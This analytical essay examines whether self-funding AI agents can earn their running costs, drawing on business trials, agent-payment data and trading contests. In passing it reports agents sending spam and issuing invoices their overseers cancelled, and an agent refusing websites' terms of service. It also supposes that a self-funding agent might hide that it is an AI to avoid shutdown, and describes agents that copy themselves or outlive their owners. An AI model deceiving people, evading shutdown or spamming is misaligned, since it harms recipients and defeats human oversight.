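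A more careful agent could probably have spent much less. The agent in the July trial read 320.7 million tokens, while all seven agents in this trial read 274 million, yet its inference cost about an eighth as much. At the July agent's cost per token, the seven agents' inference would have cost about $300 instead of $2,800, though the lab may have counted cached text differently in the two trials. The agents would still have lost money, because their only income was $5 that the Grok agent paid itself.

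The lack of income is weaker evidence about whether agents could make money dishonestly, because the lab cancelled the invoices. The Qwen agent's 50 invoices averaged $247 each. An average agent spent about $451 on inference and other costs over the three days, so two average payments would have covered its spending, though the customers might later have asked for refunds.

### Fifteen businesses run by current models

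By December 2026 newer models had replaced several of those in the Bottleneck Labs trials. But current models also lost money in Make Me a Million-Bench, which Andon Labs began on November 30. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and 77 hours to make a profit. Faisal reports that Andon Labs supplied bank accounts, debit cards, Stripe payments and web hosting, but no human help. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours and a product that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

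The table is based on the results that Andon Labs published for each business.

| Model | Sales | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 | $311 |

Fable's sales brought in $698, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). Adding the losses to that figure implies that its five businesses spent about $1,711, or $156 for every $63 sale. They recovered about 41 cents of each dollar they spent, while the agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials recovered nothing.

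These losses probably leave out the cost of inference. One of Astra's businesses lost only $18, or 23 cents an hour, which would pay for very little use of a leading model. If inference cost $5.50 an hour, as in the seven-agent trial, it would add $424 to the loss of each business.

Astra came first because it spent little. It calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice. Andon Labs attributes this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. Faisal reports that Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which would make it hard for the agent to open its own accounts. An agent this cautious would lose money slowly, but without sales it would still run out.

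### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs' two physical businesses have run for much longer. Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026, managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000 and a three-year lease, with the goal of making a profit. Luna hires staff, chooses stock and sets prices, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

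The shop's odd early stock included many candles and four copies of a book about mushrooms, and there were no price tags, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Luna had spent roughly $13,000 on running the shop by about the end of April.

Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely. Thirteen days after the shop opened, the agent wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing but that novelty brings people in only once. The shop was still losing money in mid-September, five months after it opened, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*.

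The shop also depended on people for management. In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

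It is hard to tell how much of the shop's loss comes from the AI. Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs handles all its computing, so the inference bill may not appear in the shop's accounts. Wages alone could easily exceed that bill. One attendant working eight hours at $20 an hour costs $160 a day, more than an agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial spent on inference. The shop also has to pay rent.

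### A café in Stockholm

Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026. It set up the electricity and internet, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. Baristas make the coffee and take Mona's instructions over Slack.

Early reports gave very different impressions of how the café was doing. PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) on May 15, but three days earlier, Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026) had cited Associated Press figures showing that the café had made $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that money went on setting up, so a loss in the first month was to be expected, but sales of about $200 a day didn't mean the café was profitable.

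Mona's widely reported ordering mistakes probably explain only a small part of the loss. PYMNTS reports that ten separate orders to one supplier within 48 hours wasted $106 in delivery fees. That is less than 2% of the first month's sales. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the agent bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs thinks the agent forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted in the text the model could read at one time.

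By November the main problem was a lack of customers. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. If customers spent $10 each, the café took in less than $100 a day, under half of what it made in spring. That fits Luna's remark about novelty, though the cold weather may also have kept people away.

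An invented example separates the cost of the AI from the café's other costs. Suppose each sale leaves $6 after ingredients, and the café pays $80 a day for tokens, $200 for a barista and $100 for rent. It would need 14 sales a day to cover the tokens alone and 64 to cover all three costs, or 50 if the tokens were free.

A café with fewer than ten sales a day would fail under a human manager too, and the manager would probably cost more than $80 a day. Mona's losses therefore don't show that an agent is worse than a person at running a café. But a self-funding agent has to cover its token bill whatever the reason for poor sales, and on many days Mona's income would not have covered that bill even if the staff, rent and coffee had been free.

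### Would a self-funding agent do better or worse?

Some features of these trials make a self-funding agent's prospects look worse than they are. The clearest example is spending on rent and wages, because an agent that sells online doesn't need premises or baristas.

The online trials also lasted only between one day and a little over three, and few human founders make a profit that quickly. An agent that pays by the token could wait weeks for search engines to list its site or for customers to recommend it. However, more time hasn't made Andon Labs' physical businesses profitable. Tuutti reported that the café still made no profit after being open for nearly seven months.

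Both Bottleneck Labs prompts demanded results "now", which may have hurt the agents' performance by encouraging spam and price cuts. The seven agents also had little reason to economise on inference, because it wasn't charged to their bank accounts. Their combined balance fell by only $360, which is what they spent on everything else. An agent that paid for its own tokens might use a cheaper model and run less often.

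Bottleneck Labs ran each model only once in the seven-agent trial, and a single run is a poor guide to what a model can do. In the Andon Labs contest, for example, Fable's five businesses lost anywhere from $95 to $503. All 23 businesses across the three online trials lost money. If 12% of such businesses could make a profit within a few days, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the 23 would, so the trials are compatible with a success rate of one in ten. But at $451 per attempt, the average cost in the seven-agent trial, the one success would have to earn more than $4,000 to pay for the other nine attempts.

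The Andon Labs contest banned unsolicited messages, a rule that a self-funding agent could ignore. This is a smaller concern because the agents that sent thousands of emails in the Bottleneck Labs trial sold nothing.

Other features of the trials make the results overstate how well agents would do on their own. A sponsor paid for inference in the Bottleneck Labs trials, and apparently in the Andon Labs contest and the San Francisco shop. Humans also supplied the bank accounts, payment services and leases, which an agent without a legal identity would struggle to get.

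The physical businesses also had help finding customers. Newspapers and television stations covered the shop and the café because an AI ran them, which gave them free advertising that an ordinary gift shop doesn't get. A self-funding agent might have to hide that it is an AI to avoid being shut down, and then it wouldn't get this publicity. Even if it didn't have to hide, the novelty would wear off as more agents opened businesses.

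Finally, people limited the damage from the agents' mistakes. Anthropic's staff stopped the onion contract, and Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices before Stripe or the recipients did more than complain. An agent working alone would have had to deal with the refunds and account closures itself. The Qwen agent had already reached the limits of one email service and been blocked from another within three days.

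## Earnings records of agents operating in the open

Some developers have released agents that have to earn money or stop running. The best known is Automaton, an open-source program that Sigil Wen published in February 2026. According to the project's own description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet on its first run and takes a starting instruction from whoever launched it. It works in the usual loop and pays for its server and model calls from the wallet. If it does well, it can start a copy of itself and put money in the copy's wallet. Its rules ban spam, scams and theft.

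When the balance gets low, the program switches to a cheaper model, runs its checks less often and drops nonessential tasks. When the balance is nearly gone, it makes as few model calls as possible while it looks for any source of income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. Cutting spending from $5 to 50 cents a day makes $10 last 20 days instead of two, but the cheaper model may be too weak to earn anything.

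The crypto exchange MEXC reported more than 18,000 registered Automatons within days of the launch, but registration doesn't show that an agent earned anything. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an interview summary, reports that Wen was buying server credits $1,000 at a time, that agents used them up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. At least some of the agents were therefore running on Wen's money. Wen was vague about which ways of earning worked, saying that agents with a profitable method don't advertise it. Christopher's *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (2026) says that nobody had yet verified whether the project's hosting service worked at any meaningful scale. There seems to be no independent record of how many Automatons covered their costs, or for how long.

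### A platform that publishes its agents' spending

The hosting platform build or die also shuts agents down when their money runs out, and it publishes some of their accounts. Its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) lists the eight public agents that had spent the most by April. All eight were 37 days old and sold simple services, mostly cryptocurrency data at one to five cents a call. Together they had spent $51.73, or about 17 cents per agent per day. The agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial spent more than 700 times as much.

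The eight agents seem to have earned about $1.02 in total. The platform doesn't give this figure, but each agent appears to have started with a $15 deposit, and the amounts above $15 closely match the number of paid calls. The price-feed agent, for example, had 19 calls at one cent each and a deposit of $15.19. If this estimate is right, the agents recovered about 2% of their costs. The busiest service, which tracks transfers between blockchains, had 32 calls in 37 days but would have needed about 19 a day to break even.

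The platform says that many agents earn money, but these figures suggest that few earn enough to keep running. build or die's *The Graveyard* lists 66 agents that have shut down, including one that ran 950 cycles without a caller. Users shut some of the 66 down before they ran out of money.

### What sellers of paid services take in

These agents get paid through x402, a standard that lets a program pay for a web request in a digital currency tied to the dollar. The payments appear on public blockchains, so outsiders can count them.

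AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* counted 96,056 services with measured use in December 2026. Over 30 days they received 3.15 million calls, worth $74,931 at list price, or about $0.78 per service. The top three services accounted for three quarters of that value, and the others averaged about $0.19 each.

The $74,931 is the number of calls multiplied by each seller's published price, which is not the same as revenue, because a seller might give calls away, offer a discount or test its own service. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) could trace only $32,900 of payments to catalogued sellers on Base, the blockchain that carries much of this traffic, over 30 days up to October. That is a minimum, because x402intel could match only about 30% of calls. Counts of payments are misleading too. In the week to December 2, a single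 service, X Pay, made up 69.5% of the payments that AgentMarketIndex observed.

A service is also different from an agent, since it is a web address with a price, and a company's ordinary software can answer the calls. One seller can list thousands of services. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that 25,163 services listed on Base shared only 811 recipient addresses. Two addresses had 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 combined. If the services in AgentMarketIndex had the same ratio, sellers would average about $24 a month, which is what an agent running around the clock at $1 an hour would spend on inference in a day.

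Other studies counted actual payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 84,314 sellers on Base received a total of $639,049 in x402 payments over 30 days. For *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), the data company Bitquery looked at Base sellers in August. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for payments to the wallet of each agent in a public registry.

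| Source | Who it counts | Period | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Sellers on Base | 30 days | $7.58 average |
| Bitquery | Sellers on Base | August 2026 | $2.50 median |
| Ling and colleagues | Catalogued sellers with at least one payment | Lifetime, to June 2026 | $3.96 median |
| Xiong and colleagues | Registered agents with a traceable payment | To May 2026 | $0.70 median, $16.74 average |

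The registry study comes closest to measuring agents' earnings, but it leaves out every agent with no traceable payment. If it included them, median earnings would be zero. Only 3% to 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and a working address. But the study also missed payments that went through shared wallets or escrow, so some agents earned more than it shows.

Fewer than 6% of the 80,642 sellers that took a payment in July took one in August, according to Bitquery. Among the roughly 1,300 sellers with ten or more payments in July, about three quarters were still trading a month later, as were nearly all of the 95 with at least 1,000 payments. But even a busy seller may earn very little, since 1,000 payments at August's median price of 0.6 cents come to $6.

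### Payments that go in circles

Many x402 payments on Base had no independent buyer. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to June 2026. They traced where each wallet's money came from and grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had addresses with a matching custom pattern. They classed a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself or the money never left a closed group, and as internal if the payer and seller belonged to the same group but some of the money left it.

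| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21% | 54% |
| Internal to a group | 64% | 17% |
| Everything else | 15% | 29% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times and then stopped within the same two seconds. Another operator funded 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to its own address, and 98% of the money went back to the original funder. A company that manages wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern, so internal payments aren't necessarily fake, but they aren't evidence that a seller found an outside customer.

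Faking payments is cheap because the services that relay them to the blockchain usually cover the network fee. All 136.7 million payments would cost only about $356,000 in fees. Sellers also have a reason to fake payments, because public rankings list services by the number of payments they complete.

The study estimated that genuine independent trade was worth between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only payments that reached a catalogued seller from outside its group. That is about $670 a day, enough to cover inference for 28 agents at $24 a day each if they received all of it. The upper figure would cover inference for about 3,000 agents.

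Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found a similar problem in $52.7 million of x402 payments across three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers cut the total by about half, to $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the rest looked like spending by AI agents, which he put at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. He may have missed some agents, because he assumed that any buyer that always paid the same price was an ordinary script. But an agent can sell to scripts as well as to other agents, so the $25.6 million is a better guide to its possible income than the agents' share.

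That income would come from very few customers. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* attributes 87% of the agent payments it tracks to 446 addresses. About half of all paying addresses paid only once.

The analytics firm Chainalysis takes a more optimistic view. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the firm found about 90% of active agent wallets received another deposit within 30 days, up from 71% a year earlier. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers now use agents for ongoing work. Repeat deposits are good for anyone selling to agents, but they also suggest that these agents get their money from developers and not from sales.

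A very cheap agent might still break even. The build or die agents spent 17 cents a day, which comes to about $49 over 280 days. Ling and colleagues found 624 catalogued sellers that had ever received a payment, and 134 of those had taken in at least $50. Some of them may have been paying themselves, and many were probably ordinary software, but a few dozen real customers a day would be enough for an agent this cheap. An agent that spent $24 a day would cost $6,720 over the same period.

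### Two agents' own accounts

A few agents publish their results, though nobody seems to have checked the figures. One agent, which blogs as samiopenlife, reported in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* that it had a budget of $30 a day and had been paid for only one job, a bot it built for a client in its second week. Two publishing sites then closed its accounts, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids. Like the build or die agents, it recovered about 2% of its costs.

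Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the log of an agent with $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. By the end of its second day it had 24 visitors and no sales, but two days is too short a period to mean much. It had also found a similar AI business that reported no revenue after about 200 days.

Both agents rely on their own novelty to sell their products, and their public accounts also serve as advertising. The Running Unattended agent offers a $39 guide to setting up an agent like itself, and samiopenlife sells $5 essays about AI identity and memory.

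### Gifts and speculation

An agent can also raise money by issuing a cryptocurrency token. People buy the token hoping to resell it at a higher price, and the agent can sell its own share to pay for computing. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a paper about agents that outlive their owners, describes agents on Spore.fun, a platform launched in 2024. These agents hold their own wallets and social media accounts, issue tokens to cover their running costs, and create successors. Some survived and others died out.

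Money from a token sale can pay for servers, so it counts towards break-even, but it is weak evidence that the agent can do work customers want. Token sales depend on publicity, which a famous agent may get but later agents will not once there are thousands of them. A token named after an agent also may not help the agent. MEXC reports that the community around Automaton launched its own token, and a rise in that token's price would mainly benefit its holders.

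Payment data can also make speculation look like ordinary trade. On October 25, 2025, daily x402 payments on Base jumped by about 1.5 million as people paid to create units of a new token called PING. Ling and colleagues attribute the jump to the token rather than to demand for services. Hodge also found that much of the x402 volume in late 2025 was speculative.

Gifts raise a different problem, because anyone can send money to a public wallet. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* points out that a bankrupt agent can therefore start again whenever somebody tops it up. An agent that survives this way still has sponsors, even if each gives only a few dollars.

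### What the records leave out

Most of the gaps in these records make agents look more successful than they are. People who promote agent platforms have a reason to publicise the winners, while failed agents tend to disappear. ASPERN found 17,101 registered agents whose hosts no longer respond, and a survey of the agents running today would miss them. The build or die graveyard is unusual because it keeps its failures public.

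Human help is also easy to miss. The Running Unattended log states that a person set up the agent's accounts, but samiopenlife doesn't say who provides its $30 a day. On a blockchain, a wallet looks the same whether a person or an agent runs the business behind it.

The data could also miss successful agents in other ways. An agent that took card payments or worked through a freelance marketplace would not appear in x402 data. Within that data, about $12.6 million of the payments that Ling and colleagues could not link to any group went to sellers outside the catalogue. Some of those sellers could be agents with real customers. Bitquery found one address on Base that had received 13.2 million payments from a single wallet in 52 days, at about 0.7 cents each. That is roughly $92,000, enough to pay for a great deal of inference. But the address had sent only six payments, so it doesn't look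 like an agent that buys its own model calls, unless it pays for them some other way.

Wen's claim that successful agents keep quiet is most plausible for trading, because a profitable strategy usually stops working once enough other traders copy it.

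## Trading contests and market studies

Trading avoids most of the problems that have kept agents from earning money in other ways. A trading agent needs no client, interview or track record, because an exchange takes orders from any account with enough money. On many crypto exchanges, trades also settle within seconds, so the agent doesn't have to wait weeks for a customer to pay.

Trading profit has to come from somebody. In *Brave New Backtest* (2026), the trader Kris Longmore calls "who pays you and why?" the critical question and argues that language models can't answer it. A trader can profit from knowing something that others don't, acting on information sooner, taking a risk that others want to avoid, or trading against somebody who makes a mistake. An agent that reads public news with a model anybody can rent has no obvious advantage in information. It can earn a return for bearing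 risk by holding shares, but that takes no skill. The test of its trading is therefore its excess return, which is what it earns after trading costs beyond what it would have made by holding the same assets.

### How much capital an agent needs

To cover its running costs by trading, an agent needs capital equal to its annual running costs divided by its annual excess return. At $1 an hour, running costs are $8,760 a year, so an agent with an excess return of 10% a year needs $87,600. At $6.22 an hour, the cost of the cached Fable 5.2 example, it needs about $545,000.

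An agent can reduce its inference costs by making fewer decisions. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, had models make the same 416 trading decisions. Inference cost $8.25 with Qwen 3.7 Plus (about 2 cents per decision) and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5 (about 49 cents per decision). The table shows the capital needed to cover those costs at an excess return of 10%, excluding server costs.

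| Decisions | Qwen 3.7 Plus | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every 15 minutes | $6,900 | $171,500 |
| Once a day | $72 | $1,790 |
| Once a week | $10 | $255 |

The cheaper model seems better, because Barton and colleagues found no measurable difference in decision quality. A patient agent using a cheap model would therefore need very little capital to cover its running costs if it could beat the market by 10% a year. But most professional fund managers don't beat the market.

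### Telling skill from luck

Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. A strategy that beats cash by 15% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 15%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would be very happy with.

After T years, the standard error of the average return is the standard deviation divided by √T. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of S will therefore typically have an average return S√T standard errors above zero. Statisticians usually want about two standard errors before they rule out luck, which takes

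T = (2/S)² years

An agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would have to trade for four years before its returns were reasonably strong evidence that its strategy worked. At $1 an hour, inference over that period would cost $35,040. For a 17-day contest to provide equally strong evidence, the agent would need a Sharpe ratio above 9.

When a trading contest compares several models, the best one can do well by luck alone. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests between AI models. In every contest, at least one model made money, but the median model made money in only two.

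### Alpha Arena

The best-known of these contests is Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1. Its first season, in October and November 2025, was meant to test whether a language model could trade systematically with minimal guidance, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. Six models each got $10,000 of real money and traded perpetual futures for 17 days on the exchange Hyperliquid. These contracts track the price of a cryptocurrency and let traders bet with borrowed money. The models could borrow enough to hold positions worth 20 times their own stake, so a 5% move in the wrong direction could wipe out the stake.

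Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* agree about the two models that made money but give different losses for the other four.

| Model | Return (Sina) | Return (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% | −42.0% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% | −57.9% |
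| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% | −45.6% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% | −58.7% |

On either set of figures, the six models together lost between 28% and 30% of their money. Four of the six would have done better by making no trades. Nof1 did not include a Bitcoin holding for comparison.

Qwen's profit is weak evidence of skill. About halfway through the contest, both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money, but the market then turned and most of the gains disappeared. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. The random trader matched the best model's halfway gain in about 10% of simulations. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do as well is 47%.

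These returns also seem to leave out the cost of inference. Ross reports that the models made a decision every three minutes, or about 8,160 decisions over the season. At 2 cents each, the decisions would cost about $160, and both winners would still have made a profit. At 49 cents each, they would cost about $4,000, more than Qwen's gain of $2,232.

The contest's set-up may have held the models back. They received only prices and other market data, with no news. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that language models don't handle such numerical data very well.

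For the next contest, Season 1.5, Nof1 switched to tokens that track US technology stocks and the Nasdaq index. Eight models each traded under four sets of rules for two weeks in late 2025, with $10,000 in each of the 32 accounts. One set required strict limits on losses, another let models see their rivals' results, and a third allowed much more leverage. Only six accounts made money, and the 32 accounts together lost about a third of the $320,000. Someone who just held the same stocks could have lost that much in two weeks only if the market had crashed.

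Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% when it could see its rivals' results and 12.1% across its four accounts. Aigazine put GPT-5.1 at $8,912 shortly after the contest, and Kimi K2, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek at between $5,900 and $6,400. Qwen, the previous winner, made 43 trades in the whole first season but 1,418 in a single account in Season 1.5. Grok made 158 under the same rules.

By late November 2026 Nof1 had still not started Season 2, in which models will be able to search the web and think for longer. Azhang told Bloomberg in May that handing a language model money and letting it trade alone doesn't work yet.

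### Prediction markets and currencies

On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a contract priced at 60 cents implies a 60% chance. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had six models each trade $10,000 of real money on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days. The models made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes, could search the web, and could put no more than 15% of their account into any one market. For the last month they also traded real money on another exchange, Polymarket, where they could trade in any market.

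| Model | Kalshi, 57 days | Polymarket, one month |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | no trades |

Prediction contracts have no long-run return to use as a benchmark, so the natural comparison is with holding cash, which beat every model that traded. The results also leave out the cost of inference, since Zhang and colleagues count only cash and open positions. The models may have lost less on Polymarket because they chose better markets there, or just because they risked less of their money.

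A trader can forecast accurately and still fail to make money on a prediction market, because the price already reflects what other traders expect. If a contract costs 60 cents and the event has a 60% chance, buying it earns nothing on average. Grok 4.20 made money on 52% of the Kalshi contracts it held to the end and still lost 20% overall. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which leading models' forecasts were as good as the market's but the models failed to break even.

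Because of trading costs, a model with no advantage steadily loses money. On Kalshi, the gap between the buying and selling prices was often 2 to 5 cents. A model that buys at 50 cents and can sell only at 48 immediately loses 4% of its stake. Zhang and colleagues also note that orders often failed because nobody would trade at the model's price.

HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports more mixed results from currency trading. Ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded at live prices for six weeks. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. Kimi and Seed also did well, GLM and GPT roughly broke even, and MiniMax and Claude had large losses. Qwen's gain would pay for more than a year of inference at $1 an hour. But ruling out luck over six weeks would require a Sharpe ratio of nearly 6, and luck is a more likely explanation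 for Qwen's result because it was the best of ten.

### Thousands of agents with their users' money

Barton and colleagues studied a much larger group of 3,505 agents, which traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The market consisted of 12 memecoins, which are tokens with little value beyond their popularity. All the agents ran the same Qwen model, though users could adjust settings such as risk and trade size.

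Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account kept about half its stake. Users together withdrew 92% of what they had deposited, so larger accounts presumably did better than small ones. Fees probably caused much of the loss, since each purchase or sale cost 2.3%. An agent that bought a coin with its whole account and then sold it, and did this 15 times, would have lost half its money even if prices never moved.

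Fees were a smaller problem in the company's second group, which traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June. Most of these accounts used imaginary money at real prices. By late July they had lost $217,000 in total, and they would have lost $148,000 without fees. Over one week in August, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary human traders on the exchange. Accounts with real money would probably have done worse, because the simulation filled every order at the current price and charged nothing for keeping a position open.

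Poor risk control contributed to the agents' losses. Their median leverage was five times, whether a coin's price was stable or volatile. Ordinary software that closed every position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% per position, but none of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tested made the trades profitable.

A better model may not improve an agent's trading results much. *When Agents Trade* (2025) tested agents live on stocks and cryptocurrencies and found that an agent's design affected its results more than the model it used.

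### Back-tests without hindsight

A live contest can't be rerun. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), for example, had models trade live stock and prediction markets for 50 days, and a model released later can't trade those days live. Researchers can get much more data by back-testing, which means running agents on past prices.

A language model tested on past market data may have memorized what happened. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Even very long tests have this problem. The FINSABER framework covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, but Wang points out that models' training data includes information about those years.

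Wang therefore ran each test both normally and with company names and dates hidden. The agents saw each headline only after its publication time and traded at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included. A simple rule that traded on company news seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date alone, but it lost 0.07% when he used the time of publication, because many headlines had appeared after the market closed.

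Six models traded 56 large US stocks in three periods, making decisions once a week. The table compares their average returns in the tests with hidden names to those of simpler strategies.

| Strategy | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst model | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
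| Holding all 56 stocks equally | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

Every model beat the index in 2022, but mainly because the agents kept more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they sold during the crash and missed much of the recovery. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June.

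Wang then removed the part of each return that came from the market as a whole and from styles of investing, such as buying recent winners. The remainder, called alpha, averaged −2.3% a year over 91 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, and was not statistically significant in any single run. When Wang replaced each stock an agent traded with a random one from the same industry, the results were about as good. The agents preferred companies with good news, but GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash earned about as much when they saw no headlines, or headlines about the wrong company.

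This is better evidence than any of the contests, though it covers only one year. The typical standard error of a run's alpha was 7.2% a year, so it would take about two years of data to detect a true advantage of 10% in a single agent. The average over all 91 runs is more precise, and it makes a typical advantage that large unlikely.

Wang's test also has a flaw that should have helped the agents. He chose the 56 stocks from today's large companies, so firms that shrank or failed are missing. This survivorship bias explains why holding all 56 earned 40.1% in 2020 while the index fund earned 17.2%. However, Wang tested small and mid-size models, and stronger ones might do better.

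Back-tests can also mislead an agent, because they are cheap enough for it to test thousands of strategies, and some will pass by chance. If it tries 100 worthless strategies, about two will show back-tested returns more than two standard errors above zero. Longmore similarly argues that AI leads to more false discoveries because it makes attractive back-tests very easy to produce.

### Arbitrage

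Arbitrage means buying something in one place and immediately selling it for a higher price in another, so it doesn't require forecasting. On a prediction market, one contract pays $1 if an event happens and its opposite pays $1 if it doesn't, so the pair always pays $1. A trader who buys one for 48 cents and the other for 49 cents makes 3 cents before fees.

Buying matched pairs of yes and no contracts on Kalshi needs much less capital than investing does. Kalshi pays out on a matched pair immediately, so an agent can reuse the same money. At a profit of 3 cents a pair, it would need 800 pairs a day to cover $24 of inference. The pairs would cost $776 in total, but the agent could start with a small fraction of that.

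On a blockchain, a trader may need hardly any capital. A program can take out a flash loan, which requires no collateral because the loan and its repayment are part of the same transaction. If the program can't repay, the whole transaction fails and the lender loses nothing. (Thieves also use flash loans to exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold money on a blockchain.)

Speed is the main obstacle. At 98 tokens a second, Fable 5.2 needs about five seconds to write a 500-token decision, while ordinary trading software can respond in a few thousandths of a second. On blockchains, rival programs also bid to have their transactions processed first, and those bids can use up most of the profit. An agent could write its own trading software and leave it running, which would take little inference. But its competitors already have similar programs, and many have faster connections and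 years of experience.

An agent might look for trading opportunities that take some reading to notice, such as two markets that describe the same event in different words. A language model has an advantage over simple software in this search, but only until other traders use models for it too.

An AI agent can't easily make money by copying successful traders. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026), a study of Polymarket, found that a trader's past profits don't necessarily mean that the trader has a lasting advantage or that people who copy the trades will profit. The price may already have moved by the time a copier sees a trade.

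### Why some profit remains, and why copies erode it

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained why trading profits can't disappear completely. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody could earn anything by doing research. People would then stop doing it, and prices would no longer reflect that information. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that prices must stay wrong by just enough to cover what informed traders spend on information.

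Suppose mistakes in a market are worth $240 a day to the traders who find them, and each trader spends $24 a day on inference to find them. If the traders split the $240 equally, ten can cover their costs. If the price of inference halves for everybody, 20 can cover their costs, but with 20 trading, each still only breaks even. To earn more than it spends, an agent would then have to find the mistakes more cheaply than its rivals. If it paid $12 a day while nine others paid $24, it would keep $12 a day.

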